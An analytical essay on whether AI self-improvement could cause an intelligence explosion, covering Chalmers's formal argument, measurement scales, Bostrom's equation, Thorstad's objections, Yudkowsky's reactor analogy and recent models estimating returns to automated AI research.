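Fodor's dilemma assumes that only a single quantity can grow by feeding on itself. The commenter who questioned his view of goals called the single quantity a "red herring", since an AI could improve several variables at once. An invented example shows that this is mathematically possible without combining the variables into one number called intelligence. Suppose that designing AI takes two abilities, programming and planning experiments, and that each helps to improve the other. In every generation, programming rises by a tenth of the level of planning, and planning by a tenth of the level of programming. If programming starts at 100 and planning at 50, they reach 105 and 60 in the next generation, then 111 and 70.5. After fifty generations, both are at about 8,800 and growing by 10% a generation.

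In the same example, suppose that planning stays at 50, perhaps because experiments take time and cleverness can't shorten them. Programming then rises by only 5 in each generation and reaches 350 after fifty generations. One ability that doesn't improve can therefore turn runaway growth into slow, steady growth. Fodor was right that the proportions matter, but whether any such obstacle exists is a factual question about AI research, which a definition of intelligence can't settle.

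A different response is to treat "intelligence" as a forbidden word, as in the party game Taboo, and state the intended meaning instead. The AI safety writer Luke Muehlhauser recommends this in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* (2011). He compares disputes about intelligence to the old question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. One person means vibrations in the air and the other means an experience of hearing, and once each says so, they have nothing left to argue about.

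He himself replaces the word with Yudkowsky's definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization". He includes efficiency because otherwise a gift of ten billion dollars would make a person more intelligent, since money helps people achieve almost any goal. If we follow his advice, the singularity argument becomes something like the claim that a machine that optimises more efficiently across domains than people do can build a machine that does so more efficiently still. This is clearer than saying that smart machines will build smarter ones, but less obviously true. The advice prevents debaters from switching between meanings, but someone still has to show that the new claim is correct.

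### Chalmers's explosion without intelligence

Chalmers had already made a substitution of this kind in 2010, in a section of his paper called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". He replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G may be what Pigliucci heard about at the talk, but in this argument it stands for any specific mental capacity that people can compare between systems. Chalmers makes three assumptions:

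1. G is self-amplifying. An increase in G brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to create systems with G.
2. People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
3. People care about some other capacity, H, which is correlated with G, so that a large enough increase in G always brings at least a small increase in H.

If all three are true and nothing intervenes, G explodes, and so does H. In the original argument, intelligence was both G and H. Separating them shows that the capacity driving the explosion need not be the one people hope for or fear.

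The formal version gives each system x a positive number, G(x), for its level of the capacity. A second number, G′(x), is the highest level of G in any system that x can create. Assumption 2 then says that G′ is greater than G for people. Assumption 1 says that if a later system a has more G than another system b, then

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

so that a designer with 10% more G can create systems with at least 10% more G. Let AI₀ be people and AI₁ a better system that they create, and let δ be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. By the inequality, G′(AI₁) is at least δ times G′(AI₀). But G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁), because people did in fact create AI₁. So AI₁ can create a system, AI₂, with at least δ times as much G as AI₁ has. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to each of its successors.

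If people have a level of 100 and δ is 1.1, the levels run 100, 110, 121 and so on, and by the 49th generation they have passed 10,000, a hundred times the human level. The process only has to last for enough generations to reach a level far above the human one.

The condition on H is much looser. For any level of H, there must be some level of G high enough to guarantee it. The condition fails if H levels off at some point, however high G goes. But suppose H rises by only 10% every time G doubles. That satisfies the condition, even though with δ at 1.1 H takes about 53 generations to double. The proof therefore allows an H explosion much slower than the explosion in G.

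The mathematics is sound, but a sceptic could complain that it adds very little to the premises. To say that G is self-amplifying, and that people can already create systems with more of it, is close to saying that G will explode. Still, Chalmers shows which factual claims would be enough for an explosion, and none of them uses the word "intelligence". The objection that the word has no precise meaning therefore does not apply to this version of the argument. Critics would need to argue that no self-amplifying capacity exists, or that nothing important increases with it.

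A teacher in the audience at Berkeley parodied the argument in a way that helps show how much it depends on the first of these claims. Chalmers found the parody one of the most interesting responses he had come across. In it, a superteacher is someone whom existing teachers have taught to surpass them all at every teaching activity. Teaching people to teach is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". The reasoning copies Good's almost word for word, but people have taught teachers for thousands of years without such an explosion.

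Chalmers suggests that the parody may fail because it is unclear whether anyone can train a superteacher by extending ordinary methods. It is also unclear whether a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, especially as every pupil's brain has limited capacity. Teaching ability is therefore a poor candidate for G in the formal argument. A defender of Good's argument can reply that AI designers, unlike teachers, can change the capacity of what they work on by adding memory or altering the architecture. That difference may be enough, but it needs a separate argument, because the parody has the same form as Good's argument.

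### Programming ability as G

Chalmers's own example uses programming ability as G and some specific reasoning ability as H. In 2010 he thought it reasonable that people could create systems that program better than they do, and that those systems could create better programmers in turn. Programming is a more promising choice than teaching because it produces programs, which can themselves write programs.

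The first difficulty is that programming ability is also a bundle. One system may write short functions flawlessly while another is better at organising a large project, and as with A and B, neither may be clearly ahead. A narrower choice of G, such as the speed of writing code that passes a given set of tests, would be easier to compare between systems but less likely to be self-amplifying, because fast, correct code is only part of what makes a good AI system. Training a language model also takes data and a great many computer chips. A model that programs 10% better than its predecessor, but has the same chips and data, might produce a successor that is only slightly improved. Chalmers allows for a bundle by letting several capacities amplify one another, as in the two-ability example, but then all the important ones have to improve.

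The other difficulty concerns H, because abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in artificial systems, as Chalmers accepts. He expects an explosion in programming ability to carry over to science more readily than to happiness. Language models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, but judgment lags behind coding in METR's tests. If that gap persisted, programming ability could explode while judgment improved far less.

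Chalmers replies that machines with high G need not have H themselves, provided they can create other machines that do. This reply suits programming particularly well. Deep Blue's programmers could not have beaten Kasparov, but their program did. Superhuman programmers might likewise write programs that surpass them at science or strategy. The reply is strongest where a programmer can tell whether the new program has succeeded, as in chess, where games have clear results. Where success is hard to recognise, as with political judgment or wise advice, even a brilliant programmer may not know which of two programs is better.

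To turn Chalmers's conditional argument into a prediction, its defenders would have to show that some capacity of actual AI systems satisfies the definition of G. They would need evidence that systems with more of this capacity create successors with proportionately more of it, using the data, chips and time available. They would also have to show that a capacity worth caring about continues to follow G in machines, or in the systems those machines build, at levels where there is no human example to go by.

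## What it would mean for intelligence to grow

Chalmers's formal argument compares systems by ratio, so one system may have 10% more of some capacity than another. "10% more" is meaningful for weight but not for finishing places in a race, and whether it is meaningful for intelligence depends on the scale used to measure it.

### Scales and rescaling

In 1946 the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how much their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale only ranks things, as finishing places do, so any renumbering that keeps the order loses nothing. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale, but the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as mass, has a true zero, so "twice as much" is also meaningful. The fourth type, the nominal scale, only labels things, like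 the numbers on football shirts.

Exponential growth means a constant percentage gain, which only a ratio scale can show. Suppose three successive machines score 100, 110 and 121, a rise of 10% each time. On an interval scale, we can add 900 to every score, which shrinks the rises to about 1%. The gains are still 10 and then 11, so an interval scale can show that progress is speeding up, but not the percentage by which intelligence has grown. An ordinal scale shows only that each machine ranks above the last. IQ gives ranks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is at best an interval scale, so neither can show that intelligence is growing exponentially.

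Walsh adds that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Scores of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 have base-10 logarithms of 2, 3 and 4. Epoch's index works much like this, so if successive models gained ten points a year, their index scores would rise steadily while their odds of success on a benchmark rose exponentially. Walsh assumes that some "appropriate and reasonable scale" exists but doesn't say which one.

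Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic. In the earlier example, where people score 100 and each generation gains 10%, the 49th generation passes a hundred times the human level. If researchers record the base-10 logarithms of those scores instead, people score 2 and each generation adds about 0.04. A hundred times the human level is then 200, which the same machines would take nearly 4,800 generations to reach.

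He answers by accepting only measures that agree well enough with people's intuitions about intelligence. This excludes absurd scales but leaves many others. Nearly everyone would say that Einstein was cleverer than a mouse, but hardly anyone has an intuition about whether he was fifty times or a million times as clever.

### Hutter's chess program

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses chess to show how a change of scale can turn steady progress into growth without limit. Chess has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but this would take far too much computing to be practical. Programs can therefore approach perfection without reaching it. Hutter gives the perfect program an intelligence, I, of 1, and supposes that the best program available at any time t before 1 has an intelligence of t. He then measures the same programs by 1/(1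 − I), which grows without limit as t approaches 1.

| Time | I | 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

The last column goes to infinity at time 1, although the chess improves no faster than before. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at t + 0.001 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at t.

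A defender of the singularity argument could reply that a scale need not be arbitrary if it is tied to effects that people care about. In chess, suppose that I is the share of games in which a program makes no losing mistake. Then 1/(1 − I) is also a natural quantity, the average number of games per losing mistake. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 hardly matters to someone who wants to win one game, but for someone who needs a thousand games in a row without a losing mistake, it raises the chance of success from about 1 in 23,000 to 37%.

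We can therefore measure intelligence by one of its effects, but different effects give different scales for the same machines, and growth may look slow on one scale and explosive on another. The defender has to choose the effect first and then show that it grows. The defender then no longer needs to say how much intelligence has grown, because a claim such as "this machine can design a working drug in an afternoon" is true or false whatever the scale. Yudkowsky (2013) takes roughly this view in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He thinks that if something can build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around a star to capture its energy, it hardly matters whether anyone calls it intelligent.

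### Speed

A faster machine achieves more in a given time, so a scale based on effects tends to count speed as intelligence. Hutter separates the two by imagining a virtual world inhabited by intelligent programs. If its owners speed up everything in it, including the minds, the inhabitants have the same thoughts they would have had at the old speed. They notice no change unless they can see the outside world, which appears to slow down. Outside observers see the virtual world speed up until they can no longer follow it.

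Speeding up only the agent does make a difference, because it can think longer about each observation. But it also gets less information for each step of thinking, so Hutter suspects the benefit has a limit.

Walsh, adapting a remark of Vinge's, says that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. That is probably true of dogs, but many programs make better decisions when they run faster. A chess program with ten times as long to search can look further ahead and will usually play better. As Hutter says, extra computing power helps only if the method uses it effectively, and many learning methods stop improving far short of the best possible result.

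In his reply to critics, Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second as much as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He thinks the gap between this being and people would be at least as large as the gap between people and dogs, even if its algorithms were no better than human ones. Hundreds of minds would have to run about 158 million times faster, because that is the number of seconds in five years. But the real project spent most of its money on plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and its physicists had to wait for experiments, so the being might finish the theory in a second but not build the bomb that quickly.

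Chalmers stipulates that speed does not count as intelligence. That is fine as a definition, but a forecast of what such a being could do would still depend on how much of the work is thinking.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's proportionality thesis links gains in intelligence to gains in design ability. He calls it the most crucial assumption in his argument, but he does not always mean the same thing by it. In his 2010 paper, the thesis can be about ratios, as in his example of 10% gains. In his later reply, an increase of δ in the designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in what it designs, which suggests levels of 100, 110, 120 and so on. Both sequences eventually pass every level, but starting from 100, 10% gains reach 10,000 in 49 generations, while fixed gains of 10 take 990.

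The thesis could also fail. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Starting from 100, the levels run 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9, and they never pass 121.4 even though every generation improves on the last.

Intelligence can grow without limit even if each generation's percentage gain is smaller than the last. If the gains were 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, with the nth gain equal to 10% divided by n, intelligence would eventually pass any given level. But it would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to grow a hundredfold, so growth without a limit is not enough for an explosion.

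The time each generation takes matters too. According to a theorem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth by generations reaches infinity at a finite date only if the gains add up to infinity and the generation times add up to a finite total. The sequence 2, 4, 16, 65,536, in which each number is 2 to the power of the one before, grows very fast, but if every step takes a year, it remains finite at every date. The very slow sequence in the previous paragraph would reach infinity at a finite date if each generation took half as long as the one before.

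Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he still finds the thesis plausible because small differences in design ability between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, helped design the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) rejects this evidence because it is a single example from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and doesn't show what would happen in the hundredth round of self-improvement. He also objects that the example measures design ability instead of intelligence, and some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Finally, he argues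 that it isn't obvious that Turing's advantage in design was small. This last objection is hard to answer, because without a scale nobody can say that the difference between the designers was smaller than the difference between their designs.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom allows the difficulty of further progress to vary. As Thorstad sets it out, his equation is

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

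Optimisation power is design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Suppose a machine does all the design work on itself, so that optimisation power equals its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays at 1, intelligence grows exponentially, at a rate of I. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that progress gets easier as the machine gets smarter, intelligence grows at a rate of I × I. Starting from 1, it then follows the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 − t), which doubles by time 0.5 and goes to infinity at time 1. In Bostrom's version, which also includes a constant effort by human designers, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

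Without the human designers, the curve is the same as that of Hutter's rescaled chess program. It still goes to infinity on a logarithmic scale, but if the machine is measured by 1 − 1/I, it progresses steadily towards a ceiling of 1. Recalcitrance is defined per unit of intelligence, so whether it rises or falls depends partly on the choice of unit.

Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance relies on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposes that, with software advances included, machines' capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant design effort. Thorstad disputes both claims. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold. Transistor counts in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but few people would say computers had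 become 33 million times more intelligent. He asks anyone who does say so to explain what "intelligent" means here, and why that kind of intelligence would help a machine design a better one.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad grants that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence could grow fast enough for long enough to produce a singularity. Even if it doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Growth can also look hyperbolic for decades and then slow down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed, and the population is now a little over eight billion.

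He gives five reasons for doubt:

- Claims of such growth are extraordinary and need correspondingly strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can hold everything up. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be shortened, no improvement elsewhere will make the program more than ten times faster.
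- Physical limits are close in places. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

For the last of these, Thorstad cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. In chess and Go, at least, whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much, and a player rated 800 points above, a hundred times as much. If a program gained 400 rating points every decade, its rating would rise linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent would grow tenfold each decade. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, published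 the year after his paper, is one, though a horizon twice as long doesn't mean twice the ability.

The argument that ideas get harder to find is also incomplete, because the amount of research may grow faster than the difficulty. AI progress could therefore speed up or slow down while research productivity falls. For example, if each doubling of AI ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also doubles the amount of research that AI systems do, then progress speeds up. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third under seven, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much research, the times lengthen from 12 months to 15 and then nearly 19.

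Other assessments fall between the two sides. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to recent criticism by academic philosophers, calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI systems' abilities quickly enough to matter for safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence mixed but says the returns to software research could plausibly be high enough for hyperbolic growth.

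Thorstad's claim has become more cautious. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the working paper, Thorstad (2022), but calls them "undersupported" in the published version. "Undersupported" fits his arguments better, because he mostly shows that Chalmers and Bostrom have not justified the assumptions.

### Yudkowsky's case for high returns

Yudkowsky thinks the central question is how large the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" are, meaning how much further a mind improves by using its abilities to improve itself. He introduces the idea with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in a reactor leads, on average, to k new ones. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled only every two minutes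 because 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

He warns that the reactor is an illustration, not an argument, and then describes three scenarios for AI. In the first, k is below 1 and each gain takes exponentially more effort, so millions of copies of a great scientist achieve little more than one copy would. In the second, k is only slightly above 1, so AI gradually speeds up the whole economy and no single system matters much. In the third, an intelligence explosion occurs because k is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest without delay, by rewriting its software or obtaining more computers instead of waiting for new chip factories.

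His main evidence for the third scenario is human evolution. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* each took very roughly two million years. If gains in intelligence became exponentially harder, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. He adds that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computing to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make such changes to itself, so he expects it to grow much faster than human civilisation has.

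The second point is stronger because it identifies something AI systems could do that people could not. The evolutionary comparison, which Yudkowsky admits is heavily oversimplified, shows at most that natural selection did not face steeply diminishing returns during that period. It also assumes that the two steps were comparable gains in intelligence. In a reactor, k has a definite value because physicists can count neutrons, but there is no equivalent unit for counting thought.

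### Upper limits

Skill at noughts and crosses has a ceiling that people have already reached, because any careful player can avoid losing. In a world consisting only of this game, Hutter says, there could be no intelligence explosion, however fast the players became. Skill at chess has a ceiling too, but a very distant one. The Legg-Hutter measure also has a ceiling, which would at face value rule out an explosion. Hutter leaves the question open, because a tiny numerical advantage near the top might still decide which agents survive or gain power.

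Walsh finds another limit in computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A courier with 20 deliveries who compares every possible order has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders to check. A computer a million times faster could manage only 24 deliveries in the same time. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case, however fast the computer. But couriers don't check every order, and software finds good routes for thousands of stops by taking shortcuts. Walsh accepts that much of AI consists of shortcuts, but says they have limits too. Complexity rules out perfection, but it doesn't prevent a machine from doing much better than people, who face the same problems.

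Other proofs of a limit depend on an unusual definition. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve. Chalmers replies that superintelligence does not require this, since ordinary computation might be enough for the intelligence of mice, apes, Einstein and systems much more intelligent than Einstein. Others define self-improvement as an increase in the Kolmogorov complexity of an isolated program, which can grow only as the logarithm of time. Yudkowsky replies that a machine could invent powerful technologies without such an increase.

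Nobody knows how close humans are to the upper limit of intelligence. Hutter doubts that humans are already nearly optimal at achieving their goals, but says he can't rule it out. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, and he sees no good argument that the series ends near humans. Chalmers thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting the possibilities. Walsh agrees that there is no reason to put the limit at the human level, but sees little reason why it must be far above it.

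The room for improvement varies from task to task, as games show. Chess programs now easily beat the best human players, even though people had studied the game for centuries, but no machine will ever beat a careful person at noughts and crosses. Nobody has measured how much room for improvement there is in designing AI.

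## Measuring the feedback loop instead of intelligence

Some recent writers avoid measuring intelligence by modelling AI research instead. They ask whether better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and whether the effect is strong enough to keep progress accelerating. Research effort and software efficiency both have units, so this approach makes Chalmers's capacity G concrete enough for a company to measure.

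### Returns to research

The best-known model comes from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote in 2025 for the research organisation Forethought. It describes software progress on a fixed stock of chips. Software becomes twice as efficient when it does the same work with half the computation. If AI systems do all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the research workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI.

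Research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. The model represents this with a ratio, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative input makes the software four times as efficient. If r is ½, cumulative input has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

Suppose that AI does all the research and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long.

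| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so something would have to stop the process first. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, therefore include in their model the distance to the limits of software efficiency. They also allow for a jump in speed when AI first takes over the research, and for diminishing returns to parallel labour, since a thousand researchers working for a day usually achieve less than one working for a thousand days.

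### Estimates of r

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026, is by 22 researchers, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to 董's Chinese news report, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, they cite historical data from three areas of AI research that put r between about 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that progress could become ten times as fast in about a year and a half if AI did all the research and returns stayed in that range.

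In the simple model, most of that range gives a slower result. If efficiency triples every year at the start, a tenfold speed-up takes about 1.7 years when r is 1.9 but nearly five years when r is 1.2. The shorter forecast makes more sense if research also speeds up abruptly when AI takes it over. The 22 authors expect a much larger workforce, and estimate that a leading company's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the few thousand people it employs. How much they would speed up research depends on how well they can work in parallel.

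Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the same ratio from growth rates. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They measure efficiency by the computation needed to train a model to a given level. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold a year and the world's supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort triples every year. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ so much that r could be on either side of 1:

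| Growth in efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | r, if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining, the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues use the middle figure, which gives an r of exactly 1. They also warn that estimates of the computation used for models released since 2024 are uncertain, so the most relevant years are the hardest to measure.

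### Chips for experiments

The strongest objection to the model is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Millions of AI researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of its models. The rest went to experiments and other training runs that did not directly produce a released model.

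How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of labour and experimental computing power. A hundredfold increase in labour on the same chips raises effort tenfold. Doubling software efficiency raises effort only 1.41-fold, so r has to exceed 2, instead of 1, for progress to accelerate. If the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 describe returns to labour and experiments combined, they are all too low. If thinking cannot replace experiments at all, the extra labour adds nothing.

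Nobody knows which assumption is closest to the truth. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to find out in 2025 by studying how companies responded to changes in the relative cost of staff and chips, but their results were inconclusive. Past growth is a poor guide to what an AI workforce could do with a fixed number of chips, because companies added researchers and chips at the same time.

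A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that better researchers would run fewer useless experiments, and that efficient software would reduce the computation each experiment needs. Both effects would ease the shortage. But there is evidence that many gains in training efficiency appear mainly in large models. If so, small experiments might miss them, and better algorithms might need more training computation before they help. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100.

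Companies can also use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips. This creates another, slower feedback loop, which can face obstacles unrelated to research. In the first three months of 2026, for example, local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

The condition that r exceeds 1 applies only when AI does all the research. For the present mixture of people and machines, Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. Acceleration is self-sustaining, in their terms, if AI systems are enough to keep speeding up progress without any growth in inputs from outside, such as staff and chips. With some simplifying assumptions, this happens if

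r × e × c > 1

where c is the rise in capability from a given proportional gain in software efficiency, and e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more unit of capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benchmark results suggest that c is about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r at 1, e would have to be at least 0.15, so each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. To give a sense of scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

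They then estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later said in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Since 9% is well below 15%, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

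The true average may be lower than 9%. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research also depends on chips, whose supply doesn't grow just because engineers become more productive. But the recent gain may be higher than the average over all 16 points. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight all of it, the recent gain would be 19% a point, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the 9% estimate would be enough. The conclusion is reasonable given the figures they chose, but other published figures would reverse it. In a METR (2026) note, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

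The calculation improves on earlier arguments because it does not depend on the scale researchers use for capability. If Epoch doubled every gap between models on its index, a doubling of efficiency would add 9 points instead of 4.5, but each point would bring only half the gain in research effort, so the result would be the same. Chalmers and Bostrom needed a scale on which a percentage increase in intelligence is meaningful, whereas this model uses capability only to link software efficiency to research effort, both of which can meaningfully double.

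### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Ordinary benchmarks measure neither e nor r. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside AI companies can show how much AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic has since published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, describes the work Claude "leads" as work that the AI completed while people supervised only its general direction.

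The increase is striking, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index depends partly on the systems it is supposed to assess. The percentage also depends on how research is counted. Fifty routine tests and one decision about what to build next could count as 51 tasks, or the decision could count for more than all the tests. A model may also lead a piece of work without doing it well.

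If people's working time sets the pace of research and Claude takes over 26% of the work without using any of that time, research becomes only about 1.35 times as fast. The remaining 74% takes as long as before, and 1/0.74 is about 1.35. The gain could be larger if Claude also does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic has separately looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress and has not found one, which is consistent with this arithmetic.

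Anthropic's other measures give very different impressions. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity. But code is only one part of research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of the company's code. A more relevant test compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time.

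OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in the first half of 2026. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Willison guesses that the steepest rise began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. These figures show that researchers find the agents worth using, but spending is an input, and r depends on how much efficiency that spending produces.

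The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides a public record of output. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast, or about five doublings. METR estimated that each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. AI agents had made only small contributions so far. The contest measures efficiency cleanly, but for only one small model, and the average number of hours per gain does not show how quickly gains became harder to find.

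A steady pace also doesn't prove that the loop is weak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" for AI research, similar to Yudkowsky's k, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. This number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips. Anthropic's test can therefore detect a large acceleration that has already happened but gives little warning of one that is about to start.

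### Two definitions of an intelligence explosion

The September paper, which has 22 authors, defines an intelligence explosion by the pace of progress. According to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, the term means a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses into months or less what would normally take years. The paper considers this possible but uncertain. According to InfoCom, it lists hardware limits, the difficulty of automating all of research, and diminishing returns as things that could slow or prevent an explosion.

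Cunningham and colleagues use the same term in a much stronger sense, to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This is the strict sense that physics rules out. The September paper's definition allows an explosion to stop, so it would count if AI companies made three years of progress in six months and then ran out of ideas. A probability for an "intelligence explosion" is therefore ambiguous unless it comes with a definition.

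Defining the explosion by pace also avoids some of the trouble with scales. Suppose companies would build a system as capable as X in 2030 without automated research, but build one in 2027 with it. The saving is three years on any scale that ranks systems in the same order, whether or not it makes sense to say that X is twice as intelligent as its predecessors. But nobody can observe what would have happened without automation, so researchers have to extend the old trend, and the date they get depends on which measure they extend.

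The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has no agreed meaning either. According to METR's note, some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only when the feedback makes growth faster than exponential, and others only when AI improves itself without people. It is already happening in the first sense but not in the third. Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid it as a technical term. Observers also disagree about the facts. According to a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

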